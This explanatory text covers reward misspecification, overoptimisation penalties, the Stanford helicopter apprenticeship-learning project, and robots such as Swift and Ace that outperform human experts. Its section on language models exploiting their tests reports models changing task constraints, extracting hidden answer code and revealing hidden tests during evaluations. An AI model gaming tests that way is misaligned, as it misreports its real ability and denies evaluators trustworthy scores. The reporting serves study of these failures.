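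In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the large model's labels are correct by definition, but labels from people may be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, and the people comparing the clips approved. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded this behavior. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

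Correct labels do not guarantee a good learned objective either. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each, all labelled using the true reward. They then tested the reward models on new comparisons of the same kind, and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

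| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the good one, so the optimiser did not cause the failures. For the reaching robot, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

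In nearly all the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore predict the labels from how far the spoon had moved along a front-to-back line through the head, instead of from its distance to the mouth. The two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward then keeps rising as the spoon moves towards the back of the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in its recordings.

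Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, helped the reaching robot a great deal. This could not fix the feeding robot's error, which involved a relevant measurement. In another version of the feeding task, the researchers removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included that information.

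High accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that a learned objective is accurate elsewhere, because the test comparisons come from the same kind of behaviour as the training data. A designer usually sees the average error on such behaviour, but the bound depends on the largest error anywhere. Tien and colleagues found reward models with 99.5% accuracy that led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

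### Language models that exploit their tests

Some recent language models also raise their scores without doing the intended work, often where a program rather than a learned reward does the scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to software tools did this. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct final answers. Some models tried to change a task's constraints when they could not meet them. High scores did not require such shortcuts, since Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks.

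DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model, had a rate of only 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the comparison as suggestive evidence that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning caused the difference, because it covers one family of models under one test procedure. The survey also warns against inferring a general effect of model size from such rates.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small grid worlds where the visible reward leaves out a safety objective. Without any training on these tasks, the models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the safety objective, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The study attributes the problem to optimising an incomplete objective with a capable model. Such puzzles can show that the failure occurs, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

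METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR counted such exploits as cheating, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

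| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest of these estimates was more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. The evaluation does not establish what caused the cheating, but it shows how uncertain a score can be, and a claim that a learner exceeds its teacher also rests on a score.

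### Remedies and their costs

The continuing feedback that Christiano and colleagues used gives the reward model data about the places the learner now visits. They asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit with their formula. If the policy travels the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by

βx log k

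Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, although this cannot continue forever. The estimate also assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which nobody had checked. Fresh comparisons take people's time throughout training, and the learner has to misbehave before anyone can object. Misbehavior does little harm in a simulator but may do a lot on a road. New judgments from the same camera angle would not have revealed what the gripper was doing.

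Designers can also subtract a penalty from the learned reward when the learner moves away from a known policy. For language models, they usually penalise the KL divergence from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty achieved no more than stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty, which measures how far a learner's actions differ from a known policy's, is the wrong one for longer tasks. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a learner that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the known policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalised differences from the known policy in how often the learner reached each situation and took each action there. The table gives true rewards, where higher is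 better.

| Task | Known policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the learner did far worse than the policy it started from. In the traffic task, the reward was average speed, so self-driving cars blocked the slip roads to keep the motorway moving. The new penalty prevented these failures. In traffic and glucose control, the learner achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the penalty strength reported for each task using the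 true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

A penalty can also make performance even worse, as it did when Tien and colleagues added one to their robot tasks. They estimated the penalty with a trained classifier, which gave the learner something else to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a classifier, so the method needs testing in each new task.

Using several reward models can give a more cautious estimate. Suppose three models rate the short cut at 6.2, 6.0 and 1.8 points and the usual route at 4.6, 4.5 and 4.6. The short cut has the higher average (4.67 against 4.57), but a learner that goes by the lowest rating keeps to the usual route (4.5 against 1.8). Christiano and colleagues averaged their reward models, which reduces random errors but is not cautious in this sense. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite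 several studies in which pessimistic estimates or groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation.

When the short cut is harmless, a cautious learner gives up a better route because one model is wrong. Caution also fails when all the models make the same mistake. Three models trained on recordings that never show the school may all give 6.2, but they agree only because of the gap in the data.

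The learner can instead remain uncertain about the objective and ask, as in an assistance game. Asking about the lane was worth 0.81 points at even odds, but if the learner puts the chance of a problem at 5%, asking is worth only 0.14 points:

0.05 × (4.58 − 1.70) = 0.14

If the learner has never considered that a school might matter, asking seems worthless. The method takes up the driver's time and still depends on the learner being uncertain about the right things.

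### Staying near the teacher or passing the teacher

An objective that scores results allows a learner to use methods that nobody has demonstrated, including harmful ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable learner with a fixed and imperfect objective of this kind tends to produce catastrophic results, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Specifying an objective good enough to avoid this would take an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the learner's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still brings useful results, much as stopping near the peak does in Gao and colleagues' curves. The proof assumes that the learner knows its environment, that the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing, and that the objective never changes, so it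 does not cover designers who keep correcting the objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a formula for how far a learner can safely move. They start from a known policy, which here can be the teacher's, and a learned reward whose correlation with the true reward is r on that policy's behaviour. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the teacher, each in standard deviations of the reward concerned. χ² measures how far the learner's behaviour departs from the teacher's. It equals the ratio of how often the learner does each thing to how often the teacher does, averaged over the learner's behaviour, minus 1.

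In this example, each delivery is a single choice. The driver takes the usual route on half of his trips, misses the turning on almost all the others, and uses the lane by the school once in a thousand trips. The learned reward is correct except for the lane, where it is 6.20 points instead of 1.70. Across these trips, its correlation with the true reward is 0.995.

| What the learner does on every trip | χ² | Learned return | Guaranteed true return |
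|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the usual route | 1 | 4.58 | 4.44 |
| Takes the lane | 999 | 6.20 | 1.70 |

A designer who compares the guaranteed returns will choose the usual route, and the learner will then beat the driver's average of 3.19 by driving more steadily. The guaranteed return for the lane is no better than the worst case, which is what actually occurs here. If the driver had never used the lane, χ² would be infinite and the theorem would provide no guarantee.

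Now suppose there is no school and the lane really is worth 6.20. A designer who uses the same penalty will still reject the lane and lose 1.62 points on every trip. The correlation is now exactly 1 instead of 0.995, but the designer can learn this only from the one trip in a thousand that goes down the lane. A stronger penalty protects the children if there is a school but gives up the short cut if there isn't, and adjusting the penalty cannot reveal which case applies. If the driver approves the lane, the next round of training can treat it as known behaviour.

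New judgements extend the safe distance slowly, however. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among the possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that suit a given request. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.3σ, and a million raise the limit only to 4.5σ. The designer should let K grow roughly with the logarithm of pM. A smaller K wastes what the comparisons have taught, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

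In the model, the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, which might let them do better, but the same slow growth closely fitted the results when the researchers trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model.

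## Teaching a helicopter aerobatics by demonstration

A learner is less likely to exploit a faulty objective if the objective keeps it close to what its teacher does. From about 2004 to 2010, researchers at Stanford gave model helicopters such an objective. They estimated the path a human pilot was trying to fly during a stunt, and a computer then flew that path. Their project is the fullest early test of apprenticeship learning on a physical machine. Abbeel, Coates and Ng say in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that the computer flew as well as its teacher and often better.

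The helicopters were hobby models about 1.4 metres long that weighed around 5 kilograms. Garett Oku, the pilot from late 2006, flew them by radio from the ground. Helicopters are unstable, and in *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008) Abbeel compares flying one to balancing a long pole on the palm of the hand. A computer could not fly the helicopter by replaying Oku's stick movements, because they would not correct for gusts that pushed it off course.

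Behavioural cloning responds to the state of the aircraft, but an early attempt to use it to learn to fly a small plane had already failed because disturbances took the plane into unfamiliar states, according to *The Ultimate Pilot Program* in Communications of the ACM. Learning by trial and error from scratch would have caused too many crashes.

### Why a flip is hard to specify

In an in-place flip, the helicopter turns a somersault while staying roughly where it is. The rotor can push only along its axis, so the helicopter falls when it is on its side. Once it is upside down, the pilot reverses the angle of the blades and the rotor pushes it back up. A target trajectory that keeps the helicopter at one exact point is therefore impossible to fly. To specify one that it can fly, an engineer has to know how far the helicopter will drop and drift, and no textbook model predicts this from the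 helicopter's dimensions.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford at first wrote the targets by hand anyway. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, they scored each flight on 24 features, such as squared errors in position and penalties for sudden control movements. They tried to set the weights on these features with Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. So they adjusted the weights by hand to bring the computer's flying closer to the pilot's. For example, the first flip controller oscillated and the pilot did not, so they raised the penalty for sudden control movements.

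The resulting flips and rolls were reliable, but only at a novice's level. The tic-toc was harder, and every hand-written target for it failed. In this stunt, which Stanford University compares to a metronome, the helicopter points its nose up and its tail down and swings quickly back and forth by about 30 degrees.

A recording of a real flight at least shows a path that the helicopter can fly. But Oku's helicopter tended to drift during flips when he meant it to stay in place, and a computer that followed the recording would drift too. Coates, Abbeel and Ng point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations* that a learner with one demonstration can at best repeat it. Stanford's list of project videos includes flips learned from a single demonstration in June 2007 and from several that September. Using several demonstrations helped because Oku made different errors on each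 flight.

### From ten flights to one path

The full method has six steps.

1. The pilot flies for about 20 minutes and sometimes moves the sticks abruptly. A program uses the recording to fit a rough model of how the helicopter responds.
2. The pilot demonstrates the stunt about ten times, and the engineers keep the best five or so.
3. A program infers the path that the pilot intended.
4. The program uses the same demonstrations to correct the rough model at each point along the path.
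5. A controller flies the helicopter, with a penalty for departing from the path.
6. If the flight isn't good enough, the program adds the new flight data to the model, and the controller tries again.

The rough model predicts the helicopter's acceleration from its present motion and the four controls. Along the rotor's axis, leaving out terms for the helicopter's rotation, the formula is

acceleration = A·w + g + C·u + D

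where w is the speed along that axis, g is the pull of gravity along it, and u is the control that sets the angle of the blades. The program fits A, C and D to the data. The model works well for hovering, and the engineers can reuse it for every new stunt. In violent manoeuvres, its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3 g, or three times the acceleration due to gravity. Abbeel and colleagues blame this mainly on what the model leaves out, especially the air that the helicopter itself sets in motion.

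Step 3 needs more than an average of the recordings at each moment, partly because the pilot's timing varies. If each flip takes 1 second in one recording and 1.1 seconds in another, then after five seconds the helicopter is upright in the first and nearly upside down in the second. The average of the two doesn't match either flight.

Averaging the recordings can also produce a flight that is physically impossible. Suppose that at some moment the helicopter leans 60 degrees to the left in one recording and 60 degrees to the right in another, and its rotor pulls with twice its weight in both. Only half of that pull acts upwards, so the helicopter holds its height in both recordings. In the average, it is level and holds its height while its rotor pulls with twice its weight, but that much pull would make a level helicopter climb.

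Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, instead treat each recording as a distorted copy of one hidden path. Two equations describe the relationship:

z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + β(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + δ(j) + noise

Here z(t) is the intended state and controls at time t, f is the rough model, and β corrects the model's consistent errors at that point. The first equation therefore keeps the intended path close to something the helicopter can fly. In the second, y(j) is the recording at its j-th moment, and τ(j) is the matching moment on the intended path. The term δ is a slow drift in position, which the program estimates separately for each flight. Without this term, the program would have to treat the drift as noise that is independent from one moment to the next, although a helicopter two metres too far north will still be there a moment later.

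### Finding the path and the timing together

The program must estimate both the intended path and the timing of each recording, and each is much easier to estimate given the other. It therefore alternates between the two, using a version of *expectation–maximisation*.

1. Assume at first that every recording moves along the path at a steady pace.
2. Hold the timing fixed and estimate the path. At each moment, the program weighs the model's prediction against the recordings and takes account of what happens before and after.
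3. Estimate how large the various errors are, given this path.
4. Hold the path fixed and match each recording to it again, choosing the timing that makes the recording most probable.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimates settle.

Step 2 gives more weight to the more reliable source. If the model predicts a height of 10 metres, the recordings give 12, and the recordings' error has four times the variance of the model's, the estimate is 10.4 metres. Step 4 uses *dynamic time warping*, a technique from speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. The intended path has twice as many time steps as an average demonstration, and each successive moment of a recording advances one, two or three steps along the path, so a flight can run slower or faster than average.

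Step 4 uses a single best guess at the path and ignores the uncertainty about it, so each round is not guaranteed to improve the overall fit. The researchers still found that the method worked very well in practice.

The program in effect treats what the flights have in common as the pilot's intention and the differences as mistakes. If five flights have independent errors of about 2 metres, their average has an error of about 0.9 metres. A mistake that Oku made on every flight would stay in the inferred path.

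The engineers corrected some shared mistakes by giving the program advice. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, they told it that the helicopter should stay in place. They entered this as an extra measurement of the intended position, with some uncertainty because a perfectly stationary flip is impossible. For the first airshow, they added that loops should lie in a vertical plane and that a "hurricane", a fast backward circle, should lie in a horizontal one. A human instructor might give a novice much the same advice. In their 2007 abstract, Coates and colleagues describe the purpose as taking out "known expert flaws", so somebody has to know about a flaw before this method can remove it.

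### Correcting the model and flying the path

Once the program has aligned the flights, it fits a separate version of the model for each moment t of the stunt. It gives data from another moment t′ a weight of

exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

where σ is between one and two seconds. With σ at one second, data from one second away have a weight of 0.37, and data from two seconds away have a weight of only 0.02. The program still doesn't measure the air around the helicopter. But if the helicopter flies the same path each time, the air is in a similar state whenever it reaches the same point, and the model errors repeat. As Communications of the ACM explains, errors that repeat are easier to predict.

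The controller's reward penalizes squared deviations from the path and abrupt control movements. Twenty times a second, the computer plans the next two seconds of flight from the helicopter's current state. It adds a precomputed estimate of the penalties for the rest of the stunt, so that the plan doesn't leave the helicopter in a bad position afterwards. In simulation, two seconds were usually enough to bring the helicopter about 80% of the way back to the path. In winds of about 20 mph, replanning let the helicopter complete manoeuvres that it could not complete otherwise.

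The exact penalty weights mattered much less than before. When a target path is impossible to fly, the weights determine which errors the controller allows. The inferred path was nearly flyable, so a wide range of weights worked well.

Data from the computer's own flights then improved the model. As with DAgger, the data came from situations the learner itself reached, but the pilot didn't have to label anything because the sensors recorded what the helicopter did. The typical distance from the target path (the root mean square error) was 3.29 metres on the first autonomous airshow and fell to 1.75 metres after the program had learned from such flights.

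### Airshows, dead engines and chaos

The method produced a tic-toc that the helicopter flew successfully on the first attempt. The helicopters also flew two complete airshows, with loops, rolls, flips and other stunts in rapid sequence. They could repeat stunts without pausing to hover and recover. Abbeel and colleagues say they could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

They also taught a helicopter to land without engine power, an emergency procedure called autorotation. In *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (2008), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues explain that the pilot has to turn height into rotor speed, because a helicopter is hard to control when its rotor turns too slowly. In the tests, the helicopter glided down with its engine idling and disconnected from the rotor. At 9 metres it began to slow down, aiming to stop half a metre above the ground and settle gently.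 It landed without damage in all 25 tests, though 25 successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 11% at the 95% confidence level.

For the landings, the engineers took Oku's best demonstration of the slowing-down phase and slowed it further, instead of inferring a path from several flights. The landings are therefore evidence that the model and the controller work, but not that combining flights averages out the pilot's mistakes.

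In the stunt called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly about its rotor axis. Abbeel and colleagues taught this from demonstrations of ordinary flips, but the spin made the helicopter's behaviour too hard to predict. They therefore redesigned the controller to steer the disc that the rotor sweeps out, whichever way the nose pointed, and then set the spin to 320 degrees a second. At 20 commands a second, the helicopter turns 16 degrees between commands, so the program rotates each command by half that angle to compensate.

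The helicopter flew a stunt, called chaos, that was not in its demonstrations. It learned the flips from the demonstrations, but the engineers supplied the spin and the means of controlling it. Its teacher, Oku, could also fly the stunt, since flight logs he recorded for the project include it.

### Did the helicopter outfly its pilot?

The 2008 paper's summary says the helicopter exceeded the pilot's demonstrations "in all cases", but the introduction says only that it flew as well as the pilot and often better. The Register's *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware* (2008) accepted that the computer could repeat a move more consistently than the human. But it objected to the idea that helicopters were teaching themselves, and suggested that a human pilot was really programming an autopilot by flying a helicopter full of sensors.

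The evidence that the computer flew better than Oku is a set of plots and Oku's own opinion. For rolls, flips, tic-tocs and both airshows, Abbeel and colleagues plot three of Oku's demonstrations, the inferred path and one representative flight by the computer. The computer's flights stay close to the path, typically with less variation than Oku's. Oku agreed that the computer had flown better than he could in his demonstrations.

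As the teacher, Oku was the right person to ask whether the computer had done better by his own standard, and he had no obvious reason to overrate its flying. But he also built the project's helicopters and presumably knew which flights were the computer's. Scores from competition judges who didn't know who had flown each flight would have been stronger evidence.

The published error figures don't show whether the computer flew better than Oku. The 1.75 metres is the computer's distance from the inferred path, and the papers give no matching figure for Oku. Such a comparison would also favour the computer, which was trying to follow that path, while Oku was flying from his own idea of the stunt. Another figure compares the computer only with the project's earlier system, whose spread in position during rolls was about 4.6 metres, against 2.3 for the newer one.

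Several parts of the method could explain the improvement over the pilot, and the table gives the best evidence for each.

| Source of improvement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Combining several flights | The inferred loops are rounder and more consistent than Oku's, and nobody told the program to make them round |
| Advice from the engineers | The inferred loops lie in a vertical plane, as the advice required |
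| The controller | Funnels, which are steeply tilted circles, stayed within a typical error of 1.5 metres over twelve circuits on a hand-written path |

The funnels come from the earlier system, so combining flights cannot explain their accuracy. Abbeel and colleagues say that expert pilots can sustain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most, though they give no measurements of human funnels. The explanation for the loops is less clear, because the physics in the model also limits the shape of the inferred path.

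No experiment removed these parts one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the final flights. Comparing the system with the earlier one doesn't separate their effects either, because the researchers replaced the hand-written path, improved the model and doubled the number of commands per second between the two. The researchers also raised the standard before the program began by discarding about half of the demonstrations. Choosing which ones to keep was a judgement about quality, much like a simple ranking.

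Most of the gain appears to be steadier execution of what Oku was already trying to do. Some of it probably comes from faster and more precise control, since the computer corrects the helicopter 20 times a second using onboard gyroscopes, while the pilot has to watch from the ground. *The Ultimate Pilot Program* says that the learned reward defined "a much better trajectory than the expert could demonstrate". This fits the evidence from the loops, but the reward only describes how to fly a given stunt. A controller that maximised it perfectly would fly the inferred path exactly and would not look for a better stunt.

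A learner also can't tell from a path why the teacher chose it. In an engine-off landing, Oku prefers to come in fast, because he can judge the helicopter's height well and time the moment when he turns forward speed into rotor speed. The computer measures height less accurately than he does but rotor speed more accurately, so a slower approach is safer for it. The engineers therefore slowed the path down. A learner with only Oku's path to follow would have come in too fast.

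## Robots that outperform their demonstrators

The engineers themselves adapted the helicopter's landing path to its sensors. A robot could in principle learn what suits its own body by practising, as AlphaZero learned to play chess well, though the robot would have to practise in real time with one body, without the fast and exact simulator that AlphaZero used.

*Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) reports that one earlier attempt to teach a robot table tennis by reinforcement learning needed about 50,000 samples of play, and another needed about 1.5 million time steps. At one sample every five seconds, 50,000 samples would take about 69 hours. During that time, somebody has to fetch the balls, the motors wear, and a wild swing can break the arm or injure a bystander.

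Engineers can move the practice into a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But no simulator models friction, air resistance and sensor delays exactly. A learner may come to depend on the simulator's errors, and its policy then fails on the real machine.

Many physical tasks, such as folding a shirt, also lack rules that define success. Even if a camera shows every crease, an engineer still has to decide which creases matter and how to score them. The best-documented robot victories over people therefore come from sports such as table tennis, where the rules determine who wins a point.

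### A racing drone against three champions

Drone racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a program that raced three human champions. Swift's drone had the same weight, shape and propulsion as theirs and carried all its sensors and computing on board. The first drone to complete three laps of the 75-metre, seven-gate track won.

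Swift had no human teacher. It received a reward for progress towards the next gate and another for keeping that gate in view, which helps the drone estimate its position. The researchers transferred Swift from simulation to the real track in four steps.

1. They trained a policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning.
2. They flew it on the real track while external cameras measured the drone's exact position, and recorded the drone's own sensors at the same time.
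3. They modelled the differences between simulation and reality. Errors in the drone's estimate of its position looked random, so they fitted a model that gives a range of possible errors. Errors in the simulated motion mostly repeated, so a program could predict them from the most similar recorded moments.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

The helicopter team had also relied on model errors repeating along the same path. Corrections for these errors apply only to one drone on one track, so Swift would need new recordings for a different drone or track.

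The pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift then won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. A drone with an even chance in each race would do at least as well about 21% of the time, so the race results alone don't establish that Swift was the better racer. The times are stronger evidence of its speed, since its fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's.

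Swift lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent, and only two by being slower. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Swift did not account for the other drone and always aimed for the fastest expected time. A person with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. The engineers had therefore given Swift an objective slightly different from winning the race, even though the sport has a simple rule for who wins.

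Some of Swift's speed came from faster reactions. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier. It could also sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots did have faster cameras, which sent 120 frames a second compared with Swift's 30.

Swift also chose better lines, and on average it flew the shortest line at the highest speed. In the "split S", a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall, because Swift turned more tightly. The researchers suggest that Swift learned to plan over a longer stretch of track, whereas people plan at most one gate ahead. The pilots also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did, although Swift's reward encouraged it to look at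 the gate. A version of Swift with slower reactions might have had to fly wider turns, so we can't tell from the races how much of its lead came from choosing better lines.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports a similar result from time trials in June 2022, when another learned policy beat the same three pilots by flying visibly different paths. That policy got near-perfect position data from external cameras. Kaufmann and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair, because the pilots have only the view from the drone.

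Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit a gate at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. A change in lighting could also make Swift's vision fail. A competition that the organisers control is therefore a harder test than a track the researchers know well. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the program that won such a competition, with a $1 million prize pool, in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The program navigated with a single camera and also beat human champions in knockout races.

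### Table tennis against professionals

A table tennis robot faces an opponent who is trying to make it miss. The ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and often reaches the other player in less than a quarter of a second. Sony AI, a research division of Sony, built a robot called Ace for competitive matches and reported its first results in the journal Nature in April 2026.

Ace learned its strokes by reinforcement learning in a simulator. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, the simulated practice began from situations in recordings of people playing, which gave Ace realistic balls to hit. For each shot, one part of the program picks a skill at random from a repertoire, so that opponents cannot easily predict it, and another part controls the swing.

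| Matches | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First published tests | 5 elite players | Ace won 3 of 5 matches |
| First published tests | 2 professionals | Ace lost both matches |
| December 2025 | 2 elite players, 2 professionals | Ace beat both elite players and 1 professional |
| March 2026 | 3 professionals | Ace beat each at least once |
| Spring 2026 | 9 professionals | Ace beat 8 |

The "elite" players had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Ace won only one game in its first two matches against professionals. The results for December and March come from a press release by Sony AI (2026), and the phrase "at least once" means there may also have been defeats that the release doesn't count. The spring total probably includes the March matches.

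That total comes from *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026). One of the eight was Miu Hirano, who won Olympic silver medals in Tokyo and Paris and has been ranked fifth in the world. The paper is mainly about the robot's body. The engineers found that no industrial robot on sale could move fast enough, so they designed their own arm, with six rotating joints, and mounted it on a platform that slides in two directions. They recorded two players with university-league experience to find out how far a racket has to reach. Ace can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds and move the racket at 22 metres a second, slightly faster than the figure of 20 that the engineers took from elite players' smashes.

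Ace also tracks the ball with twelve sensors, some of which follow it through moving mirrors to measure its spin. The sensors provide the ball's state after a delay of only 10.2 milliseconds. The arm is symmetrical, so Ace's backhand is no weaker than its forehand, and the program could use a mirror image of each practice stroke as an extra example.

The matches followed the international rules with a few exceptions. For safety, players did not change ends. Ace serves with one hand, from a cup that a machine fills with balls. The rules let a referee allow one-handed serves for players whose disability prevents them from using both hands. In the first tests against elite players, Ace scored 16 points directly from its serve, and its opponents scored a total of 8 from theirs. Opponents who had never faced a serve from a cup may have found it unusually hard to read, so the difference is weak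 evidence that Ace serves better.

Ace's progress from losing to professionals to beating most of them is hard to explain by luck, but its cause is less clear. Sony AI reports faster shots, placement closer to the edge of the table and quicker rallies, and the first two involve choosing where and how to hit. But the engineers also fitted stronger motors, which in their model raised the smallest reserve of force in one important joint from 6% to 54%. Mukai and colleagues don't test the same policy with a slower arm or slower sensors, which would help separate the sources of the gain.

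A humanoid robot gives some idea of how much the custom body contributes. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid that predicts the ball's path with a physical model and controls its body by reinforcement learning. The robot kept up rallies of up to 106 shots with people, but its designers mention championship play only as a hope. The comparison is loose because a different team trained the humanoid differently, and the 106-shot result comes from a rally rather than a match.

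Neither the drone nor Ace had to infer an objective. They extend the evidence from AlphaZero to tasks where the simulator is inexact.

### Practice that starts from demonstrations

Most useful robot jobs have no rulebook, so engineers usually begin with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the job with a joystick or similar device (teleoperation), and the robot learns to copy the recorded actions. It can then improve by practising if a person or an automated system can signal when it has succeeded.

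In HIL-SERL, a method Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2024, a person stays beside the robot while it practises. An engineer first trains a classifier on camera images of finished and unfinished attempts, and the robot receives a reward when the classifier detects success. When the robot gets into trouble, the person takes over and corrects it. The program learns from both these corrections and the robot's own attempts. The person intervenes less often as the robot improves.

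HIL-SERL's corrections resemble DAgger's, but it doesn't treat the teacher's action as the best one. Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, so if the robot finds a faster movement than its teacher's, training favors it. On tasks such as fitting computer parts and assembling a timing belt, the robots succeeded nearly every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

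These figures compare HIL-SERL with cloned policies, not with the people who supplied the demonstrations. A cloned policy usually works at about the speed of its demonstrations, so the HIL-SERL robot was probably faster than a person using the same controls. A person doing the job by hand would be much harder to outperform.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence described a related method, RECAP, in November 2025. It trains a large model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training data include demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who take over when the robot makes a mistake.

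RECAP's learned measure of success is a *value function*, a network that estimates how far the robot is from finishing the job. If an action leaves the robot closer to finishing than the network predicted, the program labels that action as good. The model trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, but engineers request only good actions during deployment. People must still judge whether each attempt succeeded, because the value function learns from those judgments.

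Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate, again compared with the robot's earlier training. This is strong evidence that practice can make a robot better than a cloned policy, but it doesn't show that the robot folds laundry better or faster than its operators.

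### Scoring progress from video

A classifier that recognises only the finished job gives a robot little to learn from early in training, because most attempts fail. Several methods therefore train a reward model to estimate how much of the job is done. XIRL (2021) learns from videos of different bodies doing the same task, such as a human hand and a robot gripper. It trains a network to give similar codes to frames from the same stage of the task, then rewards a robot as the code for its current frame gets closer to the code for the finished state. The robot can earn this reward without copying the hand's movements.

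ReWiND (2025) adds language, so that one reward model can score many tasks. The model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates progress on the task. In recordings of successful work, progress only rises, so a model trained on them alone might predict that every video ends in success. ReWiND therefore also trains on videos that run forwards and then backwards, as if the robot had begun to undo its work, so the model learns to lower its estimate during the backward part. Robometer (2026) trains its reward model partly on comparisons between attempts, much like methods that learn from people's preferences.

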